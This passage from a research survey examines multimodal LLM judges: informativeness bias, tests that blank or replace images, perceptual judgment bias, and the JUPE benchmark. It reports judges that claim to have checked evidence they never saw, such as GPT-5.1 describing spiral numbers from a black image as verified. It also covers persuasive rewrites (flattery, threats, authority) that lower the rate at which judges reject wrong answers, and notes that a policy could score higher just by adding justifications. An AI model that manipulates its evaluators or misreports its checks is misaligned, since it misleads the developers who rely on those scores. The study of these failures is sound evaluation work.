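| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3 | 75.1 | 29.3 | 50.7 | 52.9 | 35.9 |
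| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 71.2 | 33.3 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 52.0 | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 59.2 | 63.1 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 29.5 | 27.5 |

These gains are large for a change of prompt, but three of the five judges still did worse than guessing on misleading pairs. The gains were smaller on VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o improved from 61.1% to 67.0%.

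The group accuracies also suggest that BIRCH helps mainly by making the judge better at telling which detailed answers to reject. Calculated from them, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the more informative answer was about 82% with the standard prompt and 79% with BIRCH, compared with 68% for people, so its overall preference for detail hardly changed. But when it chose the less informative answer, people agreed about 46% of the time with the standard prompt and 68% with BIRCH.

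The method depends on how accurately the judge reads the image, however. GPT-5 gave the original answers average correctness scores of 3.10 and 3.21, compared with 4.38 for anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.74 for those by the weaker LLaVA-1.5-13B. A wrong anchor can also mislead the judge, because the final prompt describes it as a reliable and accurate reference. When asked how many likes a TikTok user had received, GPT-4o wrote 5.2 million in the anchor, although the chart showed 5,200 million, and then rejected the correct answer.

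BIRCH roughly doubles the running time. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one A100 GPU, the average time per pair rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. The extra time is acceptable for a benchmark of a few thousand pairs but much harder to accept in a training run, where the reward model may have to score millions of answers.

### Human preference as the standard of correctness

All of these measurements treat the human label as correct. Zou and colleagues assume that annotators are unbiased, which makes the human bias zero by definition. But on a 100-pair sample of VL-RewardBench, Li and colleagues found an average kappa of only 0.70 between annotators, with a range from 0.56 to 0.90. If both labels were equally common, that average would mean two annotators agreed on about 85% of pairs. An annotator scored against another annotator's labels could therefore show an informativeness bias too.

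People also have good reasons to like detail. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) asked 30 participants to choose between image descriptions of similar length, some with extra facts from several human captions and others just wordier, and the participants preferred those with more facts. Kapur and colleagues count a description as more specific when it truthfully fits fewer possible images, so an invented detail doesn't make a description more specific. GPT-4o labelled informativeness without seeing the image, so its labels can't separate true details from invented ones.

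Annotators' instructions also matter. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a study of text answers, people preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Those who first checked for specific errors gave overall ratings that reflected those errors more closely. Annotators for MLLM-as-a-Judge had to ignore length, but they were asked to pick the better answer rather than verify each claim.

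A preference for the less informative answer therefore doesn't prove that the other one was false. In one misleading pair, the question is what fills the balloon a boy is holding. The preferred answer is a light gas. The rejected answer describes the balloon at greater length but never says what is inside it, which is a good reason to reject it but has little to do with contradicting the image. Pairs like this make the judges look more tolerant of false claims than they are. Annotation mistakes could also make the measured bias too low. If annotators missed an invented detail and preferred the answer that contained it, a judge that caught the mistake would lose credit.

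Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing. In one VL-RewardBench pair, people had preferred an answer that counted 27 flags over one that said there were "too many to count", although the scene had far more than 27. Correcting that label is reasonable, but if GPT-4o rates the exact count as more informative, the correction also moves the pair into the misleading group, so the corrections affect the bias measure. Another published correction is less convincing because both answers say to push a toy car to the left to bring it closer to a flag. If one is wrong about the direction, the other is too.

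The main result still holds despite these problems. GPT-4o's bias was almost the same on VL-RewardBench (58.6 points) as on MLLM-as-a-Judge (59.0), despite VL-RewardBench's stricter label checks. The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. Measuring how often judges accept false detail would require pairs in which researchers had checked each claim against the image.

Kapur and colleagues built a small set of that kind for a different purpose. They took 37 captions confirmed to be free of hallucinations and had GPT-4o-mini change one detail in each to make it false, three times per caption. They used CLIPScore to rank 5,000 images by how well they matched each caption. The correct image ranked 17th on average with the true captions and 31st with the altered ones, so CLIPScore penalised the false details. The test did not depend on which caption people preferred.

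## Tests that remove or replace the image (April 2026)

Zou and colleagues' image reliance score requires human labels and can hide changes in individual verdicts. In the same month, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested judges more directly in *MM-JudgeBias*. They had a judge score an answer, changed some other part of the input, and had the judge score the same answer again. They ran their 1,804-sample benchmark on 26 models.

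### Questions that need the picture

Removing an image is a fair test only if the answer depends on the image. Lee and colleagues collected images from 29 existing benchmarks, including photographs, tables, app screens, medical scans and exam problems. They considered the original questions too easy, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three new ones for each image and rank them. Twelve annotators then picked the best of the three, but rejected it if it conflicted with the image, strayed from its subject area, had no answer, or could be answered without the image.

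GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the answers, so the judges had answers of varying quality to score. Just over half of the samples (922) count as hard, meaning they combine several visual cues with two or more steps of reasoning.

Some questions that don't really need the image were still included. One published example asks whether the main building at a large logistics site is more likely to have textured brick or smooth metal panelling. The answer, smooth metal, relies mostly on how warehouses usually look, so a judge could reasonably accept much of it without seeing the image.

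For each sample, the judge writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Under the standard prompt, the judge must grade the answer "strictly based on how well it follows the given instruction", with no explicit requirement to check the answer against the image.

### Nine changes to the input

The answer stays the same in all nine tests.

| Name in the benchmark | Change | What a sound judge does | Samples |
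|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominance | A black image replaces the picture | Lowers the score | 205 |
| Image-dominance | An empty text replaces the question | Lowers the score | 204 |
| Response-dominance | Both of the above | Lowers the score | 204 |
| Instruction-misalignment | An unrelated question replaces the original | Lowers the score | 204 |
| Image-misalignment | An unrelated picture replaces the original | Lowers the score | 202 |
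| Detail-description | The question gains a detailed caption of the picture | Keeps the score | 200 |
| Unnecessary-image | A text-only question gains an unrelated picture | Keeps the score | 197 |
| Visual-transformation | The picture's orientation, colour, sharpness or framing changes | Keeps the score | 195 |
| Texture-insertion | The question or a keyword appears as text on the picture | Keeps the score | 193 |

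The first three changes test whether the judge detects that something is missing, and the next two test whether it detects a mismatch. The last four should not affect its judgment. Each change has its own samples, so differences in the questions may explain part of a gap between two tests.

Two of the supposedly harmless visual transformations, mirroring and flipping, can change the correct answer to a question about position. One published example asks for the slope of a line on a grid, and mirroring the grid would reverse the slope's sign.

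The captions can also be wrong. In another example, the picture is a table of singers and their vocal ranges, but the added caption describes a bald man eating at a café. Lee and colleagues don't report how common such errors are. When the added caption is wrong, a change in the judge's score may be reasonable.

### Bias-Deviation and Bias-Conformity

Bias-Deviation (BD) applies where the score should fall. If $y$ is the judge's original score and $\hat y$ its score after the change,

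$$\text{BD} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y-\hat y)_+}{y-1}\;\middle|\; y>1\right]$$

where $(z)_+$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the largest possible fall. If a score drops from 9 to 8 when the image turns black, the sample's value is $(9-8)/(9-1) = 0.125$. A drop from 9 to 1 gives 1, and an unchanged or higher score gives 0. The measure leaves out answers that scored 1 originally, since their scores can't fall.

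Bias-Conformity (BC) applies where the score should stay the same. With a maximum score $S = 10$,

$$\text{BC} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{|y-\hat y|}{\max(y-1,\;S-y)}\right]$$

If a harmless change moves a score from 9 to 8, the value is $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$. Higher values are better on both measures.

Neither measure requires human labels, because each compares a judge's scores with that judge's own original scores. But they don't show whether the original score was right. Bias-Deviation also treats a drop from 2 to 1 as equal to a drop from 10 to 1.

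Random variation also raises Bias-Deviation, because the metric counts only drops in score. Lee and colleagues ran every judge three times and report a between-run variance of 0.5 for GPT-4.1 mini. Assuming roughly normal variation and an original score of 8, scoring the same input twice would give a Bias-Deviation of about 0.06. For both Prometheus-Vision models, whose reported variance is 2.4, it would be about 0.12. A very low value may therefore mean that the judge did not respond to the change.

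The overall score is the mean of all nine results, which flatters insensitive judges. A judge that gave the minimum score whenever the question was replaced, but otherwise never changed its scores, would get 1 on five tests and 0 on four, for a mean of 0.556. Seven of the 30 sets of results fall between 0.539 and 0.570. (There are more sets than models because four models ran both with and without extended reasoning.)

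### Missing pictures and wrong pictures

The table gives Bias-Deviation for six judges, with the overall score in the last column. The average covers all 30 sets of results.

| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Unrelated question | Unrelated image | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (thinking) | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.858 |
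| o3 (high) | 0.276 | 0.354 | 0.596 | 0.986 | 0.337 | 0.675 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.296 | 0.616 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.148 | 0.138 | 0.992 | 0.160 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.989 | 0.208 | 0.566 |
| Average | 0.287 | 0.317 | 0.547 | 0.976 | 0.516 | 0.679 |

The models differ greatly when the image is black. For an answer that originally scored 9, these figures correspond to an average loss of about 7.3 points from Gemini 3 Pro, 1.5 from GPT-5.1 and 0.4 from GPT-4.1 mini, the last of which is no bigger than the rough estimate for random variation.

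Nearly every judge detects an unrelated question. The lowest result is 0.869, and three judges score a perfect 1.000. Judges can compare a question with an answer without the image, and the prompt tells them to make this comparison. GPT-5.1 is the clearest case of a judge that handles text well and images badly. It always gave the minimum score when the question was changed, but when both the question and the image were missing, answers kept about 80% of the points they had scored above the minimum.

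Judges reacted more strongly to an unrelated image than to a black one in 29 of the 30 sets of results. An unrelated image conflicts with the text, whereas a black one only removes evidence. Gemini 3 Pro is unusual in reacting strongly to both, but it often failed to detect when the question was empty. A missing question may be easy to overlook when the image is present and the answer describes it correctly.

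General ability doesn't explain the ranking. All five OpenAI models score below 0.28 with a black image and below 0.34 with an unrelated one, while every Claude model scores above 0.8 with an unrelated one. Lee and colleagues suggest that training differences are responsible, which seems plausible, but they couldn't test this. The newest of these judges date from late 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

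### Changes that should not matter

The average scores for the four harmless changes range from 0.835 for visual transformations to 0.905 for an unnecessary image. High scores here don't show that a judge uses the image, because a judge that ignores it will also be stable when the image changes. LLaVA-Critic-72B leads on three of the four tests but scores only 0.147 with a black image and 0.250 with an unrelated one.

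Lee and colleagues tested whether adding a picture to a text-only question affects a judge through the picture's content or just its presence. They compared an unrelated picture with a blank one for three judges. Stability was slightly lower with the unrelated picture for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (0.940 against 0.957) and LLaVA-Critic-7B (0.953 against 0.971). They conclude that content matters for all three judges, but GPT-5 mini showed no real difference (0.9477 against 0.9483).

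Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What the Image Shows*, found that the presence of an image mattered much more in a labelling task. They gave 13 judges sentences containing phrases such as "kicked the bucket" and told them to decide from the sentence alone how figurative the phrase was. Adding a picture of the intended meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the changes went towards the meaning shown.

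Agreement with human annotators stayed close to 54% in every condition, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

Extra text can also reduce accuracy when it is correct. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a later benchmark with six kinds of change, tested multimodal models built to make decisions. These models were more stable than their base models when irrelevant information was added, but lost accuracy on average when given descriptions consistent with the image.

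In a separate test on 200 samples, Lee and colleagues had five judges compare an original answer with a version padded with redundant sentences. Some judges strongly preferred the padded version. This makes it less likely that judges penalized padding in Zou and colleagues' length-matching experiment, though the two teams padded answers differently. The judges also tended to score their own answers higher than other models' answers, but this should have less effect on the main results, which compare each judge's scores for the same answer.

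### Thinking, size and critic training

Four models ran both with and without thinking, the extended reasoning some models produce before replying. Qwen3-VL has separate Instruct and Thinking versions, which provide two more comparisons. Each cell below gives the result without thinking, then with it.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.539 → 0.680 | 0.973 → 0.959 | 0.815 → 0.858 |
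| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.445 → 0.556 | 0.862 → 0.905 | 0.747 → 0.816 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.278 → 0.291 | 0.818 → 0.809 | 0.706 → 0.757 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.113 → 0.391 | 0.585 → 0.634 | 0.670 → 0.747 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.237 → 0.293 | 0.648 → 0.476 | 0.678 → 0.713 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.336 → 0.177 | 0.622 → 0.529 | 0.738 → 0.655 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that thinking generally helps, with Qwen3-VL-8B the only exception. This is true of the overall scores and the black-image test. But with an unrelated image, thinking lowered the result in four of the six comparisons, though the drops for Opus and Haiku were tiny. Some of the overall gain comes from other tests. For example, Opus's score for ignoring an unnecessary picture rose from 0.814 to 0.925.

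One of the Qwen figures is uncertain. The main results give the 8B Thinking model 0.529 for an unrelated image and 0.210 for a missing question, but a later breakdown gives 0.214 and 0.541, respectively. The two values were probably swapped in one of the tables. If the later breakdown is right, thinking hurt this model's response to unrelated images even more than the table above suggests.

Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has a slightly higher overall score than the 7B version (0.566 against 0.539), but it reacts less to a black image (0.082 against 0.141) and to an unrelated one (0.208 against 0.277).

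The benchmark also includes four trained critics. The two Prometheus-Vision models scored 0.540 and 0.563 overall, about as low as the weakest general models. LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 0.647 and the 72B version 0.628, both far behind the best general models. Lee and colleagues say the critics did better than their base models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, would lead one to expect. But they didn't run those base models, so their results don't show whether critic training helped.

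### A spiral that nobody could see

In one question, the picture shows a spiral of numbered squares, and the task is to add the numbers along the path, resetting the total to zero after every 5. The answer given is 6, on the grounds that the last 5 comes just before 1, 2 and 3. GPT-5.1 gave this answer 10 out of 10 both with the picture and with a black image. Its feedback with the black image included the statement that in the spiral "the last 5 is indeed followed only by the sequence 1, 2, 3".

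The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers it uses could only have come from the missing picture. GPT-5.1 claimed to have confirmed those numbers, which goes beyond giving the answer the benefit of the doubt. Two 2026 papers study this behaviour in models that answer questions. *MIRAGE* reports that models without an image often describe one that would support their answer, and that these descriptions look no different from those based on a real image. *Mirage Probes* adds that when an image is present, one can't tell from the output alone whether the model relied on it. A judge's written feedback is therefore poor evidence that the judge checked the picture.

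In the second case, the picture is a financial report, and the question is whether two funding amounts in a note add up to the budget total. The answer adds $55,140 and $3,750 to get $58,890, which it gives as matching the total. Lee and colleagues replaced the report with a photograph of elephants in water. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct recognized that the photograph was unrelated to the task, but judged that this didn't affect the task's completion and praised the answer for identifying the amounts correctly.

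GPT-5.1 treated invented evidence as real. Qwen's output identified the problem, but its verdict didn't reflect it. Better image recognition might help with the first failure, but it is less likely to help with the second because Qwen had already recognised the elephants.

In a third case, the answer identifies a patterned bag that attaches to a suitcase as a laptop bag. Given only the photograph, Claude Haiku 4.5 described the bag as looking too large for that description to fit. When the question included a caption mentioning the bag's "flat, rectangular shape", Haiku cited the caption and described the laptop as a reasonable inference. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to ignore redundant text. But the caption does support the answer, so the more serious problem is that it overrode Haiku's assessment of the photograph.

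### Letting judges abstain and changing the prompt

Lee and colleagues tested several prompt changes on GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and LLaVA-Critic-7B. The first let the judge reply "N/A" if it couldn't evaluate the answer, since a forced score for an impossible task might be weak evidence of bias.

GPT-5 mini abstained on 87.3% of samples when both the question and the image were missing, and on 52.0% when only the question was missing. It abstained on 8.8% with a black image and 4.0% with an unrelated image. Qwen abstained on 95.6% of samples when both inputs were missing, 16.1% with a black image and 45.1% with an unrelated image. LLaVA-Critic rarely abstained on any test.

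The researchers excluded abstentions from the scores. Overall results fell slightly, from 0.612 to 0.595 for GPT-5 mini, and they concluded that the lack of an abstention option hadn't distorted the main findings. But excluding abstentions discards the cases in which the judge detected the problem. If each abstention counts as a full drop in score, GPT-5 mini's result with neither input rises from 0.34 to about 0.89, while its black-image result rises only from 0.11 to 0.20. The lack of an abstention option therefore explains most of its failure when both inputs are missing, but very little of its failure when only the image is missing.

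A second change described what each score from 1 to 10 means, and it made little difference. The third told judges to examine the image, question and answer. The fourth had them list the question's requirements, check the image and answer against each one, and penalise hallucinations and missing or incorrect use of the image. The overall results were:

| Judge | Original prompt | Score descriptions | Examine every input | Check each requirement |
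|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

Checking each requirement improved some results and worsened others, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 mini's result rose from 0.111 to 0.372 with a black image and from 0.183 to 0.399 with an unrelated image, but fell from 0.995 to 0.852 with an unrelated question. Its scores also became less stable under the harmless changes. LLaVA-Critic's black-image result rose from 0.238 to 0.453, but its stability when text appeared on the picture fell from 0.864 to 0.735.

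Some of the original weakness evidently came from the prompt, which asked for a grade on following instructions. But even when the prompt explicitly told GPT-5 mini to penalise failure to use the image, the score it gave fell by well under half of the available points when the image was black.

### How much a black image can show

Users rarely send a black image, and a judge may treat one as a technical fault rather than as evidence about the answer. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argue that blanking the image measures a judge's response to the image's presence, not to its content. The four proprietary judges they tested changed 77% of verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was replaced with a mismatched one. Four general open-weight judges changed fewer verdicts with the blank image (24%) than with the mismatched one (41%).

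The two studies got different results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khanbayov and Kurban found that it changed 90% of verdicts with a blank image and 33% with a mismatched one, whereas Lee and colleagues found that it reacted more strongly to the unrelated image, with or without thinking. The studies used different questions and prompts, and Khanbayov and Kurban counted changed verdicts while Lee and colleagues measured how far the score fell. A judge's response to one kind of missing evidence apparently doesn't reliably predict its response in another test.

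Lowering a score only partly can also be reasonable. Without the picture, a claim is unverified but may still be true, and the judge can still check the reasoning and whether the answer addresses the question. A drop from 9 to 5 might be fair, yet it gives a Bias-Deviation of only 0.5, so Claude Opus 4.5's 0.680 is not clearly worse than Gemini 3 Pro's 0.912. This argument doesn't justify GPT-5.1's feedback on the spiral, which described numbers that weren't there as verified, and it hardly justifies scores that barely move across about 200 questions chosen because they need the picture.

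High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. A black image is so obvious that weak visual perception can't explain a judge's failure to react, but reacting takes very little visual skill. Even an unrelated picture usually conflicts with the question as well as the answer, so a judge can detect the mismatch from the general topic without checking a single claim. Such a judge might still be unable to tell a black laptop from a silver one. Testing that ability requires a counterfactual edit.

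## Judges that can read the image and still accept the error (June–November 2026)

Changing one visual detail in the answer takes less work than making a counterfactual edit to the image. In 2026, researchers used such changes to investigate why judges accept false claims.

Li and colleagues had blamed poor perception for the errors on VL-RewardBench, while Zou and colleagues put more weight on informativeness bias. The cause matters for developers because better vision would help a judge that misreads the picture but would do little for one that reads it correctly and then relies on the text.

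### Asking the judge directly

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to measure both causes. Their test pairs a correct answer $r_c$ with a copy $r_p$ that contains a false visual detail. A judge shows perceptual judgment bias on a pair if

$$s(x,r_p) \ge s(x,r_c)$$

where $s$ is the judge's score and $x$ is the question and image. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives both answers 4 points has made an error.

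The definition then compares the human-verified visual facts, $\pi^*(v)$, with what the judge perceives, $\pi_J(v)$. If the two differ, the judge misread the image. If they match, the judge read the image correctly but still did not penalise the false detail, a failure that Park and colleagues call response anchoring.

Nobody can observe $\pi_J(v)$, so the researchers used direct questions about the image as a stand-in. They counted a wrong ranking as a misreading if the judge also got the direct question wrong, and as anchoring if it answered correctly. The images came from MLLM-as-a-Judge, and the figures are percentages of all pairs.

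| Judge | All errors | Misreading errors | Anchoring errors | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5 | 14.0 | 16.4 | 69.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 76.6 |
| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B (their trained judge) | 14.3 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 85.7 |

Anchoring accounts for 54% of Qwen's errors and 60% of Flex-Judge's. These shares are probably somewhat too high, because when a judge answers the direct question correctly by guessing, its error is counted as anchoring instead of misreading.

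The shares also don't show how damaging each problem is when it occurs. Suppose Qwen answered 80% of the direct questions correctly (an invented figure). It would then misjudge about 21% of the pairs where it read the image correctly (16.4 out of 80) and 70% of those where it misread the image (14 out of 20). Misreading would make an error much more likely, but anchoring would still cause more errors in total because the judge usually reads the image correctly.

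In a second comparison, Park and colleagues also damaged the altered answer's reasoning. Existing judges preferred the correct answer to the one with both flaws more than 80% of the time. When the false visual detail was the only flaw, the judges' accuracy dropped by more than 10%. Some of their apparent skill at rejecting bad answers evidently comes from noticing bad reasoning in the text.

### Training on altered answers

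The researchers built the Perceptually Perturbed Judgment Dataset to train a better judge. They took preferred answers from MMPR, an existing collection of multimodal preference pairs, and had a model change a colour, a count or a position in each while leaving the reasoning intact. A further rewrite damaged the reasoning too. An automatic check discarded rewrites that did not change the intended detail. The researchers used about 3,000 examples for training.

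The judge's task was to rank the correct answer first, the answer with only a false detail second, and the doubly flawed answer last. Three answers form three pairs, and if the judge puts $k$ of these pairs in the wrong order, its reward is

$$R = 1 - \frac{k}{3}$$

or zero if its output is in the wrong format. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several verdicts on the same example and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Four verdicts with rewards of 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, for instance, would get weights of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

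The reward deducts a third of a point when a judge ranks a false detail above the truth and the same amount when it mixes up the two flawed answers, even though only the first mistake is perceptual judgment bias.

Training reduced Flex-Judge's error rate on the altered pairs from 23.5% to 14.3% and nearly halved its anchoring errors. But the training and test answers probably came from similar rewriting, so the judge may have partly learned to recognise rewritten text, as CLIP models had learned the quirks of rule-made captions. A blind baseline on the altered pairs would help to settle this.

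Agreement with people on ordinary answers improved much less. Pairwise accuracy rose from 62.3% to 64.5% excluding ties, and from 51.4% to 52.0% including them. In an experiment with 10,000 training examples per version, training on ordinary MMPR pairs raised the correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.454. Training on altered answers with the same pairwise reward raised it to 0.458, and using the ranking reward raised it to 0.476. Ordinary preference data alone therefore produced most of the gain.

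Park and colleagues also describe their judge as comparable to GPT-4o at scoring single answers, reporting an average correlation of 0.466 for their judge and 0.439 for GPT-4o. The two averages seem to be calculated differently. GPT-4o's is the plain mean of its results on 14 datasets, but the plain mean for their judge is 0.350.

### One answer, several explanations

Judges may anchor on the explanations that often accompany answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026) introduced JUPE, a benchmark that tests this by varying the explanation while keeping the image, question and answer fixed.

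JUPE has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. The other 70 are easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. A judge sees the image but no reference answer, and it gives each answer one of four labels from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Either of the two "incorrect" labels counts as a rejection.

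One question asks which country on a chart had the second-lowest GDP per capita at the end of the period, and the answer given is Ethiopia. According to the plain justification, Pakistan's line ends lowest and Ethiopia's ends just above it. GPT-5.4 mini wrote justifications like this one after the answer, but it wrote the chain of thought together with the answer. For the persuasive versions, it rewrote the reasoning using 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to authority.

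The two controls were vacuous text, which mentions "several key visual elements" but nothing specific to the question, and an explanation taken from another question in the same field. With the second control, the Ethiopia answer comes with remarks about disease in Tajikistan. The table gives the percentage of answers rejected, averaged across 14 judges.

| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
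|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Vacuous text | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Explanation of another question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

Rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a chain of thought and 12.5 with persuasion. The paper calls this effect plausibility capture. On average, persuasive techniques lowered rejection no more than a plain justification did, and other models' ratings of how rhetorical each technique sounded did not correlate with how well it worked. Threats lowered rejection by 15.2 points and a dense list of information by 14.4, although the models had rated these two techniques at opposite ends of the rhetorical scale.

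Even when the judges had labelled a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" on its own, they accepted it 36% to 39% of the time once a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when vacuous text was added. The vacuous text provides a baseline, since some verdicts would change on any rerun or with any extra text in the prompt.

The controls show that the explanation has to support the answer. Vacuous text made judges slightly stricter, and an unrelated explanation made them reject more than half of the correct answers. The judges were still grading the text, since attaching a paragraph about Tajikistan to the answer "Ethiopia" does not make that answer less correct.

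### The two judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were the only judges that rejected more wrong answers when plausible explanations were present. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%. Vacuous text had a similar effect, so the content of the explanations apparently made little difference to its judgments.

Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. All of these texts, even the vacuous one, made it better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the content of the explanations wasn't what helped. Luna did shift towards acceptance on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, but a plain justification lowered its rejection rate there by at most 4.2 points. Even at its best on the main set, Luna accepted about 60% of the wrong answers.

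The judges' ability to answer the questions themselves does not explain which ones resisted the errors. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy when answering directly, at 73.9%, but its rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by 8 to 10 points. Luna answered only 47.2% correctly. On average, the rejection rate fell by about 20 points for the open-weight judges, compared with 4 to 13 for the four affected proprietary judges. The proprietary models ran at the lowest reasoning setting their interfaces offered, so these results may not apply to judges that use more reasoning.

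### Separating the bar from the eyesight

With explanations, judges rejected both correct and wrong answers less often. This could be because they had become more willing to accept any answer, or because their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones had changed. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of human perception, can distinguish between these possibilities.

The theory treats each answer as leaving the judge with an impression of how correct it is. Impressions vary, but correct answers produce higher ones on average, and the judge accepts any answer whose impression clears a certain bar. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between them. With CRR for the share of wrong answers rejected and IRR for the share of correct answers rejected,

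$$d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR}), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\big]$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means a more lenient judge. For the average rates with no explanation and with a plain justification, the calculation is:

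| | $z(\text{CRR})$ | $z(\text{IRR})$ | Criterion $c$ | Discriminability $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (42.4%, 23.3%) | −0.19 | −0.73 | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Plain justification (29.7%, 12.6%) | −0.53 | −1.15 | −0.84 | 0.61 |

The criterion falls by about 0.38, and discriminability hardly changes. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* calculates both measures for each judge and then averages them, which gives a fall of 0.39 in the criterion and a rise of 0.04 in discriminability.

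The judges were lenient and not very discerning to begin with. With a $d'$ of 0.54, even a judge with no bias toward accepting or rejecting would be right only about 61% of the time.

This result favours the view that judges give the image too little weight. If an explanation made a judge misread the picture, discriminability should fall, and on average it didn't. But the 95% confidence interval for the change with a plain justification is wide, running from −0.16 to +0.26, and a loss of 0.16 would be nearly a third of the starting value. Discriminability also rose for about half of the judges and fell for the rest.

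The judges clearly made some use of the images. When the researchers gave 11 judges blank images instead, discriminability fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

### Why accuracy barely moves

Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points in the JUPE experiments because the judges accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. With plain justifications, the average judge rejected about 29 of the 96 wrong answers, down from 41 without explanations, a loss of 12 correct verdicts. It accepted about 73 of the 84 correct answers, up from 64, a gain of 9. Gemma 3-27B's accuracy rose by 1.7 to 6.7 points, while its rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 8.3 to 10.4 points.

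Whether the judge's accuracy rises or falls, and by how much, depends on the share of answers that are correct. If three quarters were correct, the same average rates would raise its accuracy from about 68% to 73%. A developer who checked only accuracy might then conclude that asking the policy to explain its answers had made the judge more reliable.

The effect on measured performance is much larger. GPT-5.4 mini answered 47% of these questions correctly. At their average rates, the judges would accept about 67% of its answers without explanations and 78% with plain justifications. A model could appear 12 points better just by justifying its answers.

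### Questions the judges could answer

The 70 easy questions are the most direct test of whether judges accept wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on average. They rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers shown alone and 77% of those shown with persuasive text. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 7.2 points when persuasive text was added.

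Misreading can't easily account for that drop. But the drop is only about half as large as on the main set, where the judges answered 52.1% of the questions correctly. Explanations seem to do more harm when the judge is less certain about the picture, though the comparison is inexact because the two sets contain different kinds of wrong answers. If so, perception and weighting are compatible accounts, because a judge that is unsure what the image shows has more reason to rely on the text.

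Visual evidence can mislead judges too. For a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The box marked that object correctly even when the answer was wrong. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 57.5% when it came with a plain justification, and 50.3% when it came with the justification and the box.

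The effect was also larger when the answer and its explanation appeared in one continuous reply, as a policy would normally write them. In that format, the average rating of wrong answers rose by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 in the standard format.

### False claims given to decision models

*MM-SystemOneBias* (November 2026) reports a similar gap in "System One" decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and output a probability for each without writing any reasoning. Their tasks include picking the next button to click, sorting documents and finding defects in factory products. The benchmark includes answer pairs from VL-RewardBench, but the experiment described here doesn't use them, so it provides indirect evidence about judges. The task closest to judging is deciding from screenshots whether an on-screen job is complete, which a reward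 model for a computer-using agent might also have to do.

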